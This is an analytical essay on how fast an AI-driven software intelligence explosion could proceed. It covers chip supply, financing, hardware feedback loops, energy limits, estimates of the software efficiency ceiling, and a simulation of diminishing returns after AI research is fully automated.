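Once a company has used up its reserve of existing chips, it has to wait for new chips before it can do larger training runs. New chips also supply more compute for experiments and for AI researchers. If the returns to software research are too low for self-sustaining acceleration, the pace of progress eventually depends on how fast companies add chips.

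Suppose that AI does all the research, that r is below 1, and that the stock of chips grows at a steady rate. Each doubling of the stock doubles both research labour and experiment compute, which in Davidson and Houlden's equation pays for r/α doublings of software. The better software adds more labour, which pays for r times as many doublings again, and so on. For each doubling of chips, the total number of software doublings is

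(r/α) × (1 + r + r² + …) = r / (α × (1 − r))

The table uses their value of 0.5 for α.

| r | Software doublings per doubling of chips | Yearly growth in effective compute if chips grow 3.3-fold | If chips grow 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 120-fold | 5.1-fold |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 16-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 6-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 0 | 0 | 3.3-fold | 1.5-fold |

After the initial jump from automation, progress slows towards these rates. Once software nears its limits and r falls to zero, effective compute grows only as fast as the stock of chips. The figures for higher r are optimistic because they assume that training takes no time and that extra labour can partly make up for missing experiments.

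### Growth in chips and training runs

The total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Growth has recently been slower. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a 2.6-fold increase over one year, or a doubling every nine months.

The slower rate may last, judging by chip sales. The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100, but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales stay on this trend, total capacity will also grow about 2.5-fold a year, because a stock eventually grows at the same rate as the additions to it. There are weak signs of a further slowdown, but this may just be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Sales can also jump. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped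 computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter and about a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

Growth in arithmetic capacity also understates growth in the capacity to run AI researchers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

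The largest training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that they have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, give about fourfold a year over the past decade. Longer runs explain much of the gap between growth in training runs and growth in chips, since 3.3-fold annual growth in chips and 1.4-fold annual growth in duration multiply to 4.6-fold. Once runs reach their best length, duration will stop adding to this growth.

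Leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and kept growing fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the total.

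### What delays new chips

An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with stacks of very fast memory. Manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory, not logic dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. Spending more on logic dies would therefore have done little to increase output that year.

Compute was still scarce in 2026. In May, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year, most likely because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much compute. If packaging and memory are still the bottleneck, higher prices will increase the supply of chips only slightly until manufacturers expand production of both.

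Finished chips also need a building and electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, so computing capacity per watt at the largest sites grows by roughly 40% a year.

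| Step | Typical time | What more money can do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Installing chips in a finished data centre | Weeks to three months | Little, because the step is already short |
| Getting a new chip design into factories and producing a stock | Many months | Outbid other customers for the chips that factories already make |
| Building a data centre | Up to two years | Build at several sites at once, or rent a finished one |
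| Building a new chip factory | Years | Start more factories, for use years later |

A company can get more compute fastest by taking over existing capacity from another buyer. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic far more compute but did not increase the world's supply of chips. Companies can also pay for more construction, but money alone is not enough, because developers need permits, equipment and a large connection to the power grid. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic's suppliers saved time by using five sites where developers had already secured much of what they needed.

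### Whether companies can raise the money

Epoch AI identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for Anthropic's new data centres. Investors committed $34.5 billion for just over one gigawatt of TPU systems and about $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. That comes to at most $45 billion per gigawatt, about three quarters of it for the computing systems. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive gave a similar estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI forecasts that its capacity will be in the "low double-digit" gigawatts at the end of 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, the expansion could cost around $500 billion.

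Anthropic could borrow so much partly because its suppliers share the risk. If it stops paying for the chips, Broadcom has to cover most of the lenders' losses, and Google gives similar support for the buildings. The largest part of the chip loan is $24 billion, has Broadcom's support and pays 5.75% interest. A smaller part without support, whose investors recover their money only after the others, pays 8.5%. The danger that investors refuse to lend at all is greater than the danger of higher interest. Paying 8.5% on the $24 billion would cost Anthropic about $0.7 billion more a year, which is small beside its annualised revenue of over $47 billion in May 2026.

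Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. AI shares then fell sharply, which may have made investors less willing to lend.

The fall will probably have little effect on the supply of compute in 2027, because companies have already ordered and financed much of it. Anthropic's lenders expect to pay out about $24 billion for chips by the summer of 2027. Projects for 2028 and later are more exposed to the fall. The large cloud companies have less spare cash to pay for these projects themselves. In June, Epoch AI expected investment by five of them to start to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

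Even if confidence returns, investment cannot keep growing much faster than the economy. Genewein and colleagues attribute the recent growth in compute to yearly increases of 1.5-fold in compute per dollar and 2.5-fold in spending. If compute per dollar keeps improving at that rate, companies would have to spend 2.7 times as much each year to increase compute fourfold. Epoch AI suggests that spending could be $1 trillion in 2027. If it then grew 2.7-fold a year, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030 and about $135 trillion in 2032, more than the world economy now produces in a year.

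Cunningham, Halperin and colleagues list power, capital and economic growth among the possible limits on compute. They also describe how more capable AI could relax these limits by raising economic output or a company's revenue, which would pay for more chips. This already happens within individual companies, but compute could keep growing fourfold a year into the 2030s only if AI made the whole economy grow far faster than it does now.

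If spending stopped growing, the stock of chips would still increase, because factories would keep adding to it. If each year's additions were 1.5 times as large as the previous year's, a stock that had just grown 2.6-fold would grow about 1.9-fold, 1.7-fold and 1.6-fold over the next three years. Growth would approach 1.5-fold a year, so AI progress would slow over several years rather than stop abruptly.

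### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, and they assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective training compute, A × T. They also assume that experiment compute is the only input that limits software research:

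growth rate of A = a × E^λ × A^(−β)

When E grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows λ/β times as fast. If training and experiment compute also grow at the same rate, then

growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where s is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute. The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and λ/β represents the software improvements that come from more experiments. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

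The rule holds only if s stays constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use much the same software but differ in training compute. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in nearly straight lines with similar slopes, over about four orders of magnitude. The lines flattened slightly for the largest models, partly because the ratio of data to model size also changed.

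One forecast uses OpenAI's plans for spending on compute, under which growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown, and AI that completes them 80% of the time is delayed by 7 years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 7 months before the slowdown and every 14 months afterwards, a milestone four doublings into the slow period would arrive 28 months late, and one eight doublings in would arrive 56 months late.

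Recent progress has been faster than this rule implies. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so fourfold yearly growth in compute should double horizons every six months. Horizons have doubled about every four months since 2023. METR also found that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, although experiment compute may have grown faster. Both observations suggest that research labour also matters. If so, the forecast delays are too long.

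The forecast also assumes that more AI researchers bring no progress unless experiment compute grows. This rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start, so the forecast is not evidence against one. But its main result does not depend entirely on that assumption. In the formula at the start of this section, AI does all the research and labour counts in full, but the long-run pace of progress is still proportional to the growth of chips as long as r is constant and below 1. Automation means each new chip adds more to progress, but a slowdown in chip growth still slows progress by the same percentage.

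### If software improves faster than chips

In a very fast intelligence explosion, AI researchers might discover how to build a far more capable system before there were enough chips to run it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes a simple model of this case, in which infrastructure limits what companies can deploy but not what researchers discover.

The model assumes that superintelligence takes 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and that the available compute grows about 28% a year. In one scenario, software research takes nearly 12 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. The delays then depend on how much compute is available when software reaches human level. The paper tries three amounts, and its assumptions imply these delays:

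| Available compute, relative to what human-level AI needs | Delay to human-level AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | None | None |
| 2 times | None | 3.8 years |
| 0.75 times | 1.2 years | 7.7 years |

Actual chip capacity has grown far faster than 28% a year. At 2.6-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes less than five years, so none of the three cases would delay superintelligence in the 12-year scenario. But in the paper's fastest scenario, software goes from human level to superintelligence in 0.45 years. Even 2.6-fold yearly growth would add only about 50% to chip capacity in that time. To avoid any delay, companies would need to start with about 65 times the compute that human-level AI requires.

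All these numbers are illustrative, and better software could reduce the compute that superintelligence needs. The model also separates discovery from deployment more sharply than is realistic for AI research, because a company that lacks the chips to run its best new AI researchers will also make fewer discoveries. The paper notes that compute can affect research directly but leaves this effect out of the example.

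### AI that designs and builds chips

AI could also speed up the supply of hardware. Forethought distinguishes two feedback loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines TSMC uses). Better designs and processes let the same number of factories produce more compute, which runs more AI researchers. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories, equipment, power supply and robots.

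Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff. Chip research needs physical experiments, and specialists pass on much of their knowledge without writing it down. Automating factory construction also requires advanced robots, so it will probably come last.

A better chip design does not improve the chips already in use. Suppose the total capacity of installed chips is growing 2.6-fold a year, and factories switch immediately to a design that is twice as powerful, making as many chips as they would have made with the old one. After a year, total capacity is only about 60% higher than it would have been without the switch. In practice the switch would take longer, and a feedback loop that depends on building new factories would be slower still.

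Both loops may nevertheless be stronger than the software loop. In the past, doubling all the inputs to hardware research was associated with about five doublings of computation per dollar. Those inputs include equipment and experiments as well as people, so extra AI labour alone would achieve less. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself, the chip-technology loop about 65%, and the chip-production loop about 80%. If robots can make everything that robots and factories need, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in their design makes growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could weaken the effect.

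Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion in their review of economic models. Machines that do all the work of production, including building more machines, would raise economic growth dramatically even if people still did the research. Automating only the research might not have this effect.

The hardware loops also have a lot of room to grow. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the limits from energy.

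| Source of growth | Calculation | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips | From 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule | 6.5 |
| More chips, using energy on Earth | 100 times AI's share of electricity × 3,000 times today's energy supply | 5.5 |
| More chips, using solar power in space | A billion times more energy | 9 |

The efficiency limit comes from Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing a bit of information always uses energy. A joule allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Davidson and colleagues assume ten erasures per operation on 8-bit numbers. If practical circuits need 100, the limit is one order of magnitude lower. Reversible computing, a chip design that avoids erasing information, could exceed this limit. Within today's chip technology, Davidson and colleagues expect only about a 200-fold gain, or two orders of magnitude.

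These limits are so distant that they barely affect how fast hardware can grow in the next few years. If the energy efficiency of chips rose 1.5-fold each year, it would take 37 years to improve by 6.5 orders of magnitude. If production grew 2.6-fold each year, it would use up the 5.5 orders of magnitude of growth possible on Earth in about 13 years, but long before then, companies would have to build power plants and factories far faster than they do today.

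### How weak loops can combine

A software loop too weak to sustain acceleration on its own could still do so together with a hardware loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for sustained acceleration in an economy where research in one field makes research in other fields more productive.

Suppose that r is 0.6 in both software and chip technology. AI does all the research, and the labour available to each field doubles whenever either software or chips become twice as good. Then suppose an outside boost doubles AI labour once. With only the software loop, the boost produces 0.6 doublings of software, which add 0.6 doublings of labour, and those produce another 0.36 doublings of software. With both loops, the boost produces 0.6 doublings of software and 0.6 of chips, which together add 1.2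 doublings of labour, more than the original boost.

| Round | Doublings of labour added by the software loop alone | By both loops together |
|---|---|---|
| Initial boost | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 6.2 |

In this example, growth accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1. If r for software is 0.8, r for chip technology needs to be only a little over 0.2. The example doesn't even count the extra compute that better chips supply for experiments. With more fields, economists write the strength of every connection in a matrix and check whether its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, exceeds 1.

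Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Literally infinite growth is impossible, and the result depends on how the different kinds of research affect one another. But the result means that evidence of an r below 1 for software on fixed hardware does not rule out an explosion in which hardware grows too.

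An explosion that depends on better chips would be slower than one driven by software alone, because each round has to wait for new chips. In the example, the number of doublings gained would double every year if software and chip improvements both took three months to add labour. If chip improvements took a year instead, the rounds would overlap, and the number would eventually grow by about 35% a year. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops outside software may take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for software.

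## How far software could go on fixed hardware

If the number of chips stays fixed, all further progress has to come from software, and it cannot continue forever. Davidson and Houlden point out that a basic calculator will never match a top human expert, whatever program it runs. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A device that does a thousand operations per second would need more than 30,000 years to match one second of the brain's computation. A program more efficient than the brain's might need far fewer operations, but it would still need some minimum number.

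They estimate that when a company first automates all its AI research, its software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below the effective limit. At the recent pace, that gap equals 6 to 16 years of overall AI progress, or 12 to 32 years of progress from software alone.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that even 6 OOMs more effective compute, a millionfold increase, might give a company 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. By that estimate, a company that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts would end with 30 million, each surpassing a top expert in ability by about three times as much as a top expert surpasses a median one.

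### Gains upwards and downwards

Better software lets a company get more capability from the same compute (an upwards gain) or the same capability from less compute (a downwards gain). Researchers measure an upwards gain by estimating how much compute the old software would have needed to match the new model.

The upwards and downwards gains can differ a lot when a method works better at large scale. Suppose a transformer performs as well as an LSTM, the older design, trained with 1,000 times as much compute. The upwards gain is 1,000-fold. If the LSTM had only as much compute as that transformer, a second transformer could match it with 145 times less, based on the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured. This downwards gain is smaller because the transformer's advantage shrinks in smaller training runs.

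Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is for upward gains, meaning more capable AI from the same compute. They think there could be much less room for downward gains, meaning the same capability from less compute, because no software could train human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses to produce one token. Upward gains are the relevant kind for a company that keeps all its chips busy and wants more capable AI researchers.

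### From the first automated researchers to human learning

The first part of the estimate compares AI training with human learning. If a person's brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it does about 10²⁴ FLOP in the thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) it takes to become an expert. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate the company's research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, which is 4 orders of magnitude more.

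The comparison assumes that the finished AI does as much useful research per unit of compute as a human brain, which fits the definition of full automation. If the company trains the AI for about four months at 10²¹ FLOP per second and then runs it on the same chips, it gets the equivalent of a million people. If it has 1,000 human researchers, that is the equivalent of 1,000 people for each researcher, or roughly 30 copies of the AI that each think 30 times as fast as a human.

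The estimated range is 2 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) because both the brain's computation and the size of the training run are uncertain. In early 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gap at 5 OOMs, expecting GPT-6 to take 10²⁹ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra probably took about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives a gap of about 3 OOMs by the same calculation. Astra cannot do all of OpenAI's research, but if a model only slightly larger could, the company would have less room to improve than the central estimate suggests.

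This part has better support than the rest, because people already learn this efficiently. Some of that efficiency comes from evolution, which shaped the brain, but the human genome holds only about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, so it cannot contain much of what an expert knows. It is less clear that chips can match the brain's efficiency, since the brain's hardware and learning methods evolved together.

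### Beyond human learning

In the second part, Davidson and Houlden estimate how far the best possible learning could exceed human learning. They list seven possible improvements and guess a range for each.

| Improvement | Gain in efficiency | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a brain of a given size | 10- to 100,000-fold | 1–5 |
| Learning only what is relevant | 3- to 10-fold | 0.5–1 |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold | 0.5–2.5 |
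| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold | 0.5–2 |
| Combining and extending the best human variations | 3- to 10-fold | 0.5–1 |
| Better learning rules | 3- to 30-fold | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3- to 10-fold | 0.5–1 |
| Total | | 4–14 |

The second row reflects the limit on relevant learning time, which is at most about eight hours a day even for a specialist. The physical constraints include slow signals between distant parts of the brain and synapses that can change only in response to their immediate surroundings. Computers can adjust every weight in a network at once and use the same weight in many places. The figure for human variation comes from a rough calculation that equates each doubling of the computation in lifetime learning with 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points corresponds to about a tenfold increase. Better coordination means that AIs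 could exchange their internal states directly, whereas people have to put their thoughts into words.

Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range from 14 to 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs), partly because 14 seemed extreme and partly because they may have counted some gains twice. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs from the first part gives a total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

More data is the largest factor. With every factor at the middle of its range, it supplies 3 of 9 OOMs, and the three factors that concern data together supply more than half. These three are also the most likely to overlap, because choosing only relevant material is one way to improve the material, and a learner with better material needs less of it. The factors that concern the brain's design overlap too, because some people may learn faster as a result of better learning rules in their brains. Coordination differs from the other factors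 because it makes a team of trained AIs more productive without making any of them easier to train.

Even separate improvements may not multiply in full, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined several changes to the transformer.

Adding all the low ends and all the high ends of the ranges also exaggerates the uncertainty if the factors are independent, since all seven are unlikely to be low or high together. If each factor, and the gap to human learning, were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a log scale, the uncut total would average 13 OOMs, with a 90% chance of falling between about 10 and 16. But the same people made all the guesses, so their errors are probably correlated.

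These ranges rest on little evidence. A LessWrong commenter on Davidson and Houlden's paper asked why better learning rules should bring at most a 30-fold gain, when the known laws of physics would allow 300-fold or 3-million-fold. Davidson replied that he had asked various people how learning could improve beyond the brain's level and how large they guessed the gains would be. He called this factor "especially ungrounded", because it covers every improvement that the other factors leave out, and agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model's range. He still considered the answers some evidence, since the people he asked might have suggested no large improvements.

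### Does the Chinchilla rule apply to brains?

The largest factor depends on applying the Chinchilla rule to people. Under this rule, a language model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat each of the brain's 10¹⁴ or so synapses as a parameter and each second of a 30-year education as one data point, which gives 10⁹ data points. Under the rule, the brain should learn from 2 × 10¹⁵ data points, two million times as many.

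The formula that DeepMind's researchers fitted to their language models shows how much compute this imbalance would waste. With N parameters and D tokens,

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The second term is the loss from having too small a network, and the third is the loss from having too little data. For the brain they are 0.007 and 1.24, so nearly all the avoidable loss comes from a lack of data. A network with 250 million parameters trained on 8.4 billion data points would reach the same loss. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per data point, or 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which is 4.9 orders of magnitude less than the brain's 10²⁴. Tamay Besiroglu did a similar calculation for Davidson and Houlden and got 4.5 orders of magnitude.

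James Tillman, on Forethought's podcast, doubts the estimate because it implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. The formula above similarly implies that a learner that divided the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP optimally between synapses and data would have about 40 billion synapses, 1/2,400 as many as a human brain, and would need 130,000 years of experience at one data point per second.

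Needing thousands of years' worth of data is the less serious problem for AI. Davidson and Houlden argue that brains probably learn from too little data because animals do not live for thousands of years. A larger brain may burden an animal much less than a longer childhood would, but AI can process thousands of years' worth of text in weeks.

The tiny-brain argument is harder to accept. Today's language models have far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, and they make up for it by training on far more data than any person sees. A run like Astra's uses hundreds of times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning. These models are evidence that a small network can do expert work after enough training, but not that this takes less compute than the brain's way of learning.

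The formula also wrongly predicts that a human brain would perform no better than a language model with 250 million parameters, about the size of the smaller versions of GPT-2. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists why networks need so much more data than people do as an unsolved puzzle. If brains learn by a better rule, nobody knows what balance of size and data would work best under it. DeepMind's researchers fitted the formula to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, so extending it to 10¹⁴, the number of synapses in a brain, would be a long extrapolation even for a language model.

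Counting one data point per second is also arbitrary. In *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big*, an online discussion of the same idea, one participant asks what principle would rule out half or twice as many. The choice matters a great deal, as the table shows by changing only the number of data points and keeping the brain's lifetime computation at 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Data points per second | Compute that an ideal balance would save |
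|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 OOMs |
| 10 | 3.1 OOMs |
| 100 | 1.3 OOMs |
| 1,000 | None |

Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a completely different rule, which is why their range for this factor goes down to 1 OOM. This partly answers Tillman, though his objection is a good reason to give the top of the range little weight. Dropping the factor would reduce the seven factors' total from 4–14 OOMs to 3–9. With the gap to human learning added, software would still have 5 to 15 OOMs of room to improve, or 5 to 11 if the other factors overlap enough to justify the same cut of 4 OOMs.

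### Compared with gains so far

Most of Davidson and Houlden's range, which has its middle at 11 orders of magnitude (OOMs), is above any efficiency gain that researchers have measured in AI. Davidson and Houlden cite a drop of 2 OOMs over three years in the training compute needed to match GPT-2, and they found no examples that were much larger. By 2026 the drop for GPT-2 was 2.8 OOMs, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the efficiency gain for the largest training runs is 3.5 OOMs.

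In measurements reviewed by Genewein and colleagues, training efficiency improved three- to sixfold a year. At those rates, a gain of 11 orders of magnitude would take 14 to 23 years.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because gains measured at a fixed level of performance, such as GPT-2's, are downwards gains. If upwards gains were larger by the same proportion as in the transformer and LSTM example, 2.8 OOMs would become 3.9. Davidson agreed on LessWrong that this weakens the case against a high ceiling. He suggested measuring upwards gains directly by training the best possible model with GPT-2's compute, then extrapolating from 2019 results to estimate how much compute the old software would have needed to match it. He knew of no such measurement.

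Other technologies have improved further. A reader discussing Davidson and Houlden's paper noted that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that early transistors were much worse than anything evolution had produced, so much of that progress was catching up with biology. He estimated that chips could eventually do about 6 OOMs more computation per joule than the brain. Gains of several OOMs over biology therefore seem possible in hardware, which makes them a little more plausible in software.

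### How returns fall on the way up

The height of the ceiling matters less than how soon research becomes harder on the way to it. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. Acceleration then ends when r drops below 1, which happens after this fraction of the distance in OOMs:

1 − 1/(starting value of r)

| Starting r | Acceleration ends if the ceiling is 6 OOMs away | 11 OOMs away | 16 OOMs away |
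|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | After 1.0 OOM | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

With their median r of 1.2, progress starts to slow after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 11 to 16 OOMs therefore extends the acceleration by less than one OOM. This helps explain why Davidson found that a much higher ceiling hardly changed the chance of three years' progress in one year, although it made the most extreme outcomes more likely.

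Davidson and Houlden say the assumption that returns fall steadily could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the ceiling, for instance because further progress needs experiments too large for the chips to run. Or they might stay near their starting value until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling.

Logistic growth, the usual model for a population that runs out of space, is close to the second case. Ord uses it to show how growth can level off:

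dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here k is the growth rate at the start and K is the ceiling. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k × (1 − A/K). When software is 2 OOMs below the ceiling, A/K is 0.01 and growth has slowed by only 1%. At 1 OOM below, it has slowed by 10%, so nearly all the slowdown comes in the last tenfold improvement. Ord suggests that faster-than-exponential growth could level off in a similar way, with a damping term that is tiny at first and large near the ceiling.

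The next table compares three paths to a ceiling 11 OOMs away, with r starting at 1.2 and p at 0.3. The second row combines the acceleration from an r of 1.2 with logistic damping. In the third, r drops to 0.6 after the first OOM and stays there. The figures give the pace of progress relative to its level just after full automation.

| Path of returns | After 1 OOM | 3 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 9 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
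| Steady fall to zero | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Nearly constant until the last OOM | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Early drop | 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

After 1 OOM, the three paths are almost the same. After 6 OOMs, progress is almost 20 times as fast on the second path as on the third. Measurements from the start of an explosion would therefore be little help in predicting how far it would go. On the path with a steady fall, software might never get close to its ceiling in practice, because at 9 OOMs progress is about 100 times slower than at the start.

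Ord expects another change in the shape of the growth curve before the ceiling has much effect. At first, AI shortens the time each round of the feedback loop takes, so growth speeds up. Once that time cannot get any shorter, each round may still multiply A by a constant factor, which gives exponential growth at a much higher rate than before. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would become linear. The curve bends towards a plateau only later. In this account, acceleration could end while software is still many orders of magnitude below its limit.

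### Limits below the ceiling

An explosion can also stop altogether long before it reaches the best software that the chips could run. Ord criticises discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and that then treat the resulting AI as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments to gain knowledge, could lose an unbalanced game, and could not predict some chaotic systems. He also lists several lower limits. Three of them could stop progress on fixed hardware before it reached the ceiling that Davidson and Houlden estimate:

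- The type of algorithm: the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program for the same chips.
- Training data: AI may be unable to learn some skills because the data leaves out what people know but cannot put into words, or the context in which they use it.
- The starting point: the first AI in the loop may have weaknesses that its successors inherit and cannot overcome.

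AI researchers might get past the first limit by inventing a different kind of AI. Davidson and Houlden's estimate includes some progress of this sort, such as better learning rules and even knowledge that AI writes directly into a program. But their model does not allow for current methods to stop yielding progress soon after full automation, or for a new approach to bring far larger gains.

People learn from much less data than AI does, and the data limit depends partly on this gap. In Forethought's article on data bottlenecks, Davidson expects AI to close the gap, which would greatly reduce the data it needs. But closing it would not supply the knowledge Ord has in mind, which is missing from the data altogether.

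Ord suggests that progress could also stop because an AI system becomes too large or complicated to improve further, even though a better design exists. Standard growth equations cannot produce this result, because in them diminishing returns slow growth but never stop it.

If such limits apply, two intelligence explosions could end at different levels. A company that starts with a better algorithm or better data might reach a plateau well above a rival's, even if both have the same chips.

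Ability could also plateau while software efficiency is still rising. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. He doubts that even unlimited effective compute would let current methods succeed in fields with no clear way to score results. If he is right, an AI that had gained all 16 OOMs could be far better than people at mathematics and programming but still worse at work whose quality is hard to judge.

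## Which limit would bind first

A company would probably reach the ceiling on software last. Analysts have to combine the other limits in one calculation to find out which it would reach first and how far it could get before then. Davidson and Houlden do this in a simulation that starts on the day a company fully automates its AI research, with the stock of chips held fixed.

### How the simulation works

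Four numbers determine what happens after full automation.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response of the pace to extra labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The program draws random values from these ranges many times and records how fast AI progresses each time. It draws the distance to the ceiling uniformly and the other three parameters log-uniformly, so the initial jump falls between 2 and 4 as often as between 16 and 32.

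In each case, the program repeats three steps:

- Double software efficiency, A, and add the current doubling time to the clock.
- Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)).
- Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and has supplied half of all AI progress, which lets them express their results in years of progress. Without compute growth, one year's worth of overall progress therefore requires two years' worth of software progress, or 8 doublings. A ceiling 11 years of progress away is 88 doublings away.

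This is more than the 3.3 doublings in an ordinary tenfold increase, which the previous section used to compare paths. The number is higher because the simulation measures software by the equivalent number of AI researchers instead of by training efficiency.

### The median case

In the median case, the first doubling takes 11.4 days and the second 11.0. Meanwhile r falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, with each doubling. Repeating the steps gives these results:

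| Time since full automation | Software doublings | Years of AI progress gained | r | Pace of software progress, relative to before automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 8.0 |
| 2.7 months | 8 | 1.0 | 1.09 | 10.0 |
| 4.7 months | 15 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 10.7 |
| 7.3 months | 24 | 3.0 | 0.87 | 9.5 |
| 12 months | 35.5 | 4.4 | 0.72 | 5.2 |
| 24 months | 47 | 5.9 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Progress stops accelerating in less than five months, when the company is a sixth of the way to the ceiling and has gained under two years' worth of progress. It remains very fast for a while, though. More than half of the first year's gain comes after acceleration ends, and the pace stays above its starting level until almost nine months in. After about 20 months, when the company is only halfway to the ceiling, software alone improves AI no faster than software and compute together did before automation.

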